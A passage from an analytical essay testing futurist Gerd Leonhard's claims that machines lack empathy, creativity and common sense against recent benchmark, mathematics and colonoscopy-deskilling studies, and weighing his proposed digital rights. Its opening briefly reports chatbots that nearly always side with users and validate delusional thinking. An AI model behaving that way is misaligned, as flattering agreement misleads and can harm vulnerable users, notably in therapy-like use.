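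This tendency to agree is a better argument against using ChatGPT for therapy than the one Leonhard gives. A general chatbot that nearly always takes the user's side could do real harm, and the Association for Psychological Science reports cases in which chatbots validated delusional thinking. Leonhard told Siemens that using ChatGPT for therapy was "utterly stupid" because the machine "knows nothing about human values or empathy". The ratings make that hard to defend as a claim about what the machine writes, and Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a clinical trial suggesting that a purpose-built therapy chatbot can reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety.

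### Common sense

A few years ago, it was reasonable to say that language models had no common sense. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested the common sense of 18 models in November 2026 with 544 questions that are easy for people, chosen partly because it is surprising when a leading model gets them wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

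The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four close variants, and counted a family as passed only if the model answered every variant correctly on every attempt. The top five models averaged 85.8% by this standard. A person who can count the mugs in one picture can normally count them in the next, so inconsistency in a model matters, especially to anyone who wants to leave it unsupervised.

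Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. This is roughly where Moravec would have expected trouble. The exam is therefore partly a test of visual perception, whereas common sense usually means something more like knowing that a wet dog shouldn't go on the sofa. On questions that don't depend on a picture, the best models now make few mistakes.

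### Intuition and creativity

Experts often can't say how they know what will work, and people call this intuition. The nearest thing to a test of it is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions and with the same coding agent, at least two per problem. The study used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

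The score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's for the same result, so a model that needs 20 hours on a chip when the expert needs 40 scores 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The whole interval is above 1, so the model was probably better than the experts at this and may have been much better. The problems gave quick, clear feedback, which research often doesn't. The model could also write as much as it liked between experiments, so we can't tell from the result whether it had anything like a hunch or simply reasoned at length.

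The strongest evidence on creativity comes from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs. Erdős rescaled the grid to reach *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

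In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. This is tiny, but it stays the same as *n* grows, so the new arrangements can beat the grid by any factor if *n* is large enough. Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries. Number theorists knew these systems well, but hadn't expected them to matter for points on a plane.

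The number theorist Arul Shankar said the proof showed that AI models could have "original ingenious ideas". OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck was more reserved in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* (2026), saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Both descriptions can be right, because the proof used old tools in a new way. Much of what mathematicians admire as creative consists of applying a known tool to a problem where nobody had thought to try it, and few people would count as creative if they had to invent the tool as well.

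In both cases, though, people chose the problems. Jaffe and Sherburn count picking interesting problems as part of research taste but don't test it, and OpenAI gave its model a collection of Erdős's questions. In his 2016 post, Leonhard quoted the writer Kevin Kelly's line that computers are for answers and humans are for questions, and neither result contradicts it.

Storytelling may be another exception. Festor and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which readers found human-written stories more empathic than AI-written ones, regardless of who they believed had written them. Models have improved a lot since then, so this may no longer hold.

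Leonhard's August 2026 review of the forecasts in *Technology vs. Humanity* rates as "fully realized" his prediction that AI would routinely outpace human scientists in discovery and research. It counts consumer brain implants among the misses. The AI models that graded the forecasts mixed up his own with quoted ones, so the grades are only a rough guide.

### The reply that machines only simulate

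In the same Siemens interview, Leonhard said that machines would "properly simulate" such qualities "sooner or later" but "can't actually be emotional". The experiments don't refute this, because readers judged texts and examiners marked answers, and the scores would be the same whether or not the model felt anything. Wenger and colleagues assume that AI has no emotional experience, and their participants still preferred its replies. Rating scales can't settle the separate dispute over whether a computer could ever have feelings.

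The reply works for compassion, because someone who only acts compassionately doesn't have the feeling, but it fails for most of the rest of the list. A simulated proof that survives checking is a proof, and a simulated negotiation can end in a real contract.

It also weakens Leonhard's career advice, which depends on machines being bad at empathy. If they can simulate it well enough that people prefer the result, he can no longer say they are bad at it. According to the Siemens article, androrithms become more valuable as AI takes over routine work, and companies that invest in them will have teams "capable of doing what AI cannot". But an employer who pays for calm customers or sound plans would care that a machine feels nothing only if that made its work worse.

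Leonhard could rebuild his advice on the finding that people like to know a human is there. Wenger's participants kept choosing the human deck more often than not, and Festor and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people were willing to wait much longer for a human reply than for an AI one. This preference would support jobs in which customers are partly paying for a human's presence, as they may be in hospices and some kinds of therapy. But it was modest in Wenger's studies, and in Meincke's it mostly disappeared once people had read the advice. It is also a preference for humans more than for skill at empathy, so it gives a company little reason to send its staff on an empathy course.

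## Should these qualities be protected from automation, and how?

Leonhard says that machines can't have these qualities, and also that people must protect them from machines. Both claims can be true, because a machine can displace a quality such as compassion without having it. When sound films arrived in the late 1920s, thousands of cinema musicians lost their jobs, although the loudspeakers that replaced them couldn't play an instrument. Audiences accepted the recorded music, and cinema owners no longer had to pay an orchestra.

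Leonhard fears something similar on a larger scale. Across his posts and interviews, he describes poor substitutes replacing human contact and effort, people losing abilities they no longer use, and decisions passing to systems that have no values.

### How the loss would happen

Leonhard's early examples of substitution came from social media. In 2016 he told Umbrello that Facebook had distorted the word "friendship" and that Tinder had reduced old courtship rituals to a few gestures. In *Where we stand today and where we must go* (Leonhard, 2026), he called the problem the "good enough" dilemma and blamed AI companies for trying to replace human wisdom with machine logic. The finding that readers often prefer an AI's comforting messages makes substitution more likely, but it doesn't show that people who use chatbots see less of their friends.

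Leonhard's usual example of a lost ability is handwriting. He told Jazdzewski that being unable to write by hand would be no great problem in itself, but that the brain develops along with the writing. By October 2026 he was more worried about tacit knowledge, which is know-how people can't easily put into words. He thinks it may shrink as people leave more of their thinking to machines.

Leonhard calls the last stage "abdication". In the 2026 interview, he imagined people asking an AI whether to marry someone or whom to vote for. In *Must-Read* in September 2026, he recommended a text by Ron Bodkin on "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of society without any single moment of takeover. This could happen even if nobody lost any skills. For example, a bank may let software decide on loans because software is cheaper, though its loan officers are as capable as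 ever.

### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The doctors then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared those from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

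Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. After they started using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The study's before-and-after comparison was not randomised. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025) points out that the patients in the two periods differed, that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and that there were too few examinations to follow each doctor separately. One of the differences strengthens the result. The later group contained more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have gone up. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed,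 so the doctors may mostly have missed the less dangerous growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. Its search found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills in this way.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 points the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

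| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. A moderate loss is still possible, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

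Pedersen and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits both results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish doctors may have come to expect help and looked less carefully, without losing their skill. If so, the effect might wear off once doctors stop using AI. But it would also mean that the drop occurred even though the Polish doctors regularly practised without AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is no established remedy for lost skills.

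Even a confirmed loss of skill would not settle what hospitals should do. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials, with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. A patient whose doctor always has the AI may be better off, even if the doctor has become worse at working alone. The loss matters when the AI fails, when a hospital doesn't have it, or when someone needs to notice that it is wrong.

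Finding polyps is very different from the qualities on Leonhard's list. Zhou also mentions an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than people who wrote without AI. Essay writing is closer to creativity, but less effort during a task isn't the same as less ability afterwards. It seems plausible that someone who lets a chatbot write their condolence letters becomes worse at consoling people, but neither colonoscopy study shows this, so it needs separate evidence.

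### What Leonhard has proposed

In September 2016 Leonhard wrote that people would need to "national-parkize" their idiosyncrasies to keep technology from diminishing or eradicating them. The image suggests a protected area with strict rules, but he didn't say which parts of life it should cover. That same year he told Umbrello that society should invest as much in humanity as in technology, and that machines should not have ethics. The book also recommends that people of proven practical wisdom supervise the most dangerous technologies, rather than developers, companies or military officials. He proposed a Global Digital Ethics Council to set the ground rules.

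The book's most specific proposals are five new human rights, which Leonhard reprinted with small changes in *Five new human rights for the Digital Age* (2017):

- **To remain natural.** People should be able to work, shop and use public services without putting technology on or inside their bodies.
- **To be inefficient** where this "defines our basic humanness". Digital health checks, for example, should not become the only approved way to get a diagnosis.
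- **To disconnect.** People should be able to go offline and stop others from tracking them.
- **To be anonymous**, for instance when voicing political opinions or getting medical advice, though not in online banking.
- **To employ people instead of machines.** Companies that do so should not be at a disadvantage, and governments could offer them tax credits or tax companies that replace many of their staff.

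The book also contains fifteen commandments, which Leonhard collected in *The 15 “We shall not” statements from my latest book* (2019). Four oppose merging people with machines or redesigning human nature. Four more would bar machines from governing people, escaping human control, taking over essential democratic functions or making moral decisions. Two reject surveillance as a substitute for trust or a means to total security. Three defend real-life culture, human flaws, and "mistakes, mystery, accidents, and chance". The other two warn against technology whose main purpose is to create addiction, and against mistaking a neat algorithm for an accurate picture of human life. Leonhard admitted that some might be "idealistic, impractical, utopian", and offered them to start a discussion.

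The commandment on moral decisions is a problem because it also forbids people to equip robots "to challenge our decisions". Taken literally, this would stop a chatbot from telling a user that it is dangerous to stop taking their heart medicine. The commandment is also hard to reconcile with Leonhard's complaint, in *The AI Emergency* (2026), that AI companies don't make alignment with human values a top priority. A system that acts in line with human values needs something that functions as ethics, whatever its makers call it. Leonhard could resolve this by saying that machines may follow moral limits set by people but may not make the final decision.

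In his December 2025 interview with Siemens, Leonhard gave companies an order of priority for using AI, called CAVA. Cognification, or using AI to find information and think faster, comes first. Then come augmentation, with tools such as translation, and virtualisation, such as testing a computer model of a factory. Automation comes last. He said, without giving a source, that the first three provide about 80% of AI's real value, and he advised companies to keep a human in the loop "for the time being".

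His 2026 proposals are more political. He told Jazdzewski that countries should negotiate limits on AI as they did on nuclear weapons, and that a global council of thirty or forty people should advise voters on questions such as genome editing without running anything itself. He argued that values, ethics and decision-making should remain with people. In October he said autonomous AI should have no authority over the electric grid, the financial system or weapons. In his Barcelona talk in November, he added that if AI "owns" the work, all citizens must own some of the AI.

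Citizen ownership of AI companies would do little to protect androrithms directly. A public fund that held shares in these companies could pay everyone a dividend, which would help people who lost their jobs. But it wouldn't keep anyone in practice at negotiating or consoling, and it might weaken opposition to automation by making automation less painful.

### What could become a rule

Some of the proposals could be written down as laws or company policies, and others still lack the definitions that a rule would need.

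| Proposal | Form it could take | What someone would have to define |
|---|---|---|
| Right to remain natural | Ban on requiring implants for a job | Whether it also covers phones and headsets |
| Right to disconnect | Employment law | Which jobs are exempt |
| Right to employ people | Tax credit or automation tax | What counts as replacing a person |
| Human control of value decisions | Duty to name a person who decides and answers for it | Which decisions, and how much checking |
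| Citizen ownership of AI | Public investment fund | Its size and who runs it |
| Automation last | Company policy | When a manager has tried the alternatives enough |
| Equal investment in humanity | Budget target | What counts as investment in humanity |
| National park for human traits | None yet | What is inside the park |
| Leaders with practical wisdom | None yet | Who judges wisdom, and how |

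Governments have already adopted versions of some of these proposals. Since 2017, French law has required larger employers to negotiate with their staff about a right to disconnect. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. International IDEA's *Rights in the digital age* (2025) argues for protecting rights in constitutions because constitutional protections last longer than ordinary legislation. Constitutional protection would suit a right to anonymity better than an automation tax, whose rates a government would need to change often.

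The demand for equal investment means different things depending on what counts as investment in humanity. Leonhard says that human issues, including education, get "a mere pittance" compared with AI. But governments and families spend several trillion dollars a year on education, which is probably more than the world spends on AI. If only retraining and similar programmes count, Leonhard is probably right, but then he needs to explain why their budget should match the cost of data centres.

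His broader principle that technology must serve people, planet, purpose, peace and prosperity is closer to exhortation. *The 5 Ps*, a page on his website, applies it to all technology, but he told Siemens that no decision gets full marks on all five. He said a company might give prosperity 10 and people 2 one day and reverse the emphasis the next. A company could use that scoring to defend almost any single decision to automate.

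### The case of a call centre

Leonhard told Siemens that 20 million people work in call centres and that perhaps half of the work will be automated. That could mean about ten million jobs, so he isn't proposing to save them all. Suppose an electricity company wants an AI to answer its phones. One customer calls to give a meter reading, another asks for more time to pay, and a third wants to close her late husband's account.

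A manager who followed CAVA would first give the staff AI that finds records and translates, and consider automation afterwards. The manager could then automate the meter reading, since it requires no judgement and few people would miss the conversation.

The request for more time is different, because the customer could lose their heating. In Barcelona, Leonhard said that people must remain accountable for decisions that shape other people's lives, so an employee should decide. But if the AI recommends an answer, and the employee has forty seconds to read it and accepts it 99 times out of 100, the AI is in effect making the decision. A useful rule would have to give the employee enough time, the relevant facts and the freedom to disagree without penalty. Leonhard doesn't go into this.

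The widow's call seems the clearest case for a human agent, though she may not get much empathy from one, because many call-centre workers read from a script and have a target for how quickly they finish. Leonhard often says that people are in more danger of becoming like machines than machines are of becoming human. By that standard, the company may have removed the androrithms from the job long before it bought any AI. Protecting them would mean giving staff time to talk rather than keeping the job as it is.

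Protection also costs money. If a call costs €5 with a person and 50 cents with an AI, a company that keeps its staff pays €4.50 more per call, or €4.5 million more for a million calls. Leonhard says such companies should not be at a disadvantage. Taken literally, this means either that taxpayers subsidize the whole difference or that a tax makes the AI just as expensive, in which case customers probably pay. He suggests both subsidies and taxes but gives no rates.

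Leonhard's right to be inefficient gives the most usable answer. He writes that nobody should penalise people who choose not to use digital health services. Under the same rule, the electricity company could automate most calls as long as anyone could reach a person without paying extra or waiting for an hour. A regulator could check that, but it would still have to decide how long a wait is acceptable and who pays for the staff.

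### Objections and replies

Jack Swearengen, a retired professor at Washington State University Vancouver, published the most detailed criticism of the book's proposals in *Book Reviews* (Swearengen, 2017). He complains that Leonhard uses "exponential" loosely. Leonhard claims that technology reached a "pivot point" around 2016, but an exponential curve has no such point. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, every number is double the one before, so 4 is not a pivot point. Leonhard also miscounted when he told Umbrello that it takes six doublings to get from 4 to 128, when it takes five.

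In his August 2026 review of his forecasts, Leonhard says the exponential premise was correct "until now". Fast progress since 2016 supports his sense of urgency, but it doesn't answer the mathematical point. The case for protection doesn't depend on the exponential premise. If people lose skills they stop using, they will lose them whether technology improves exponentially or at a steady pace.

Swearengen also objects that Leonhard ignores existing tools, including professional codes of ethics and technology assessment, the systematic study of a technology's likely effects on society. The US Congress had an office for this from 1972 until 1995, when it cut off the funding. Leonhard's proposed council would do similar work, so he could accept the criticism and learn from that office. Its closure suggests that an advisory body needs secure funding as well as wise members.

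As a Presbyterian elder, Swearengen thinks that secular reasoning cannot answer Leonhard's questions, and that human life has a higher purpose than happiness. Even so, he strongly recommends the book because it conveys the scale of the problem, offers at least "semi-tangible" proposals and calls for action. The reviewer in *Book review technology vs humanity*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, is even more enthusiastic and "loved this book".

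Three further objections come from the argument itself, not from Swearengen. One is that nobody can say exactly what human nature is. Leonhard's commandments forbid altering it, but people have long changed themselves with glasses, vaccines and pacemakers, and he gives no test for when a change goes too far. His proposed right to remain natural avoids much of this difficulty. It protects people who refuse an implant, and a court doesn't need to define human nature to establish whether an employer demanded one.

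Another objection is that many mistakes and inefficiencies aren't worth keeping. A missed tumour is a mistake, so the commandment against using technology to prevent mistakes, if read literally, would rule out the AI in the colonoscopy studies. Leonhard can't mean this, since he calls digital health tools "mostly a good thing". He says inefficiency deserves protection where it defines our humanness, but that only restates the question of which inefficiencies to protect. It would be more useful to ask who is harmed. Someone who gets lost in a foreign city mostly wastes their own afternoon and may enjoy it, while a doctor's error harms the patient.

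Finally, people may prefer the automated service. If a lonely person finds a chatbot more comforting than the neighbours, it seems patronising to take it away for the sake of androrithms. The best reply is that individual choices can add up to a result that nobody chose. If most customers use the machine because it is quicker, the company may close its human line, and those who wanted a person lose the option. This justifies keeping a human alternative available, and perhaps subsidising it, but not stopping anyone from choosing the machine.
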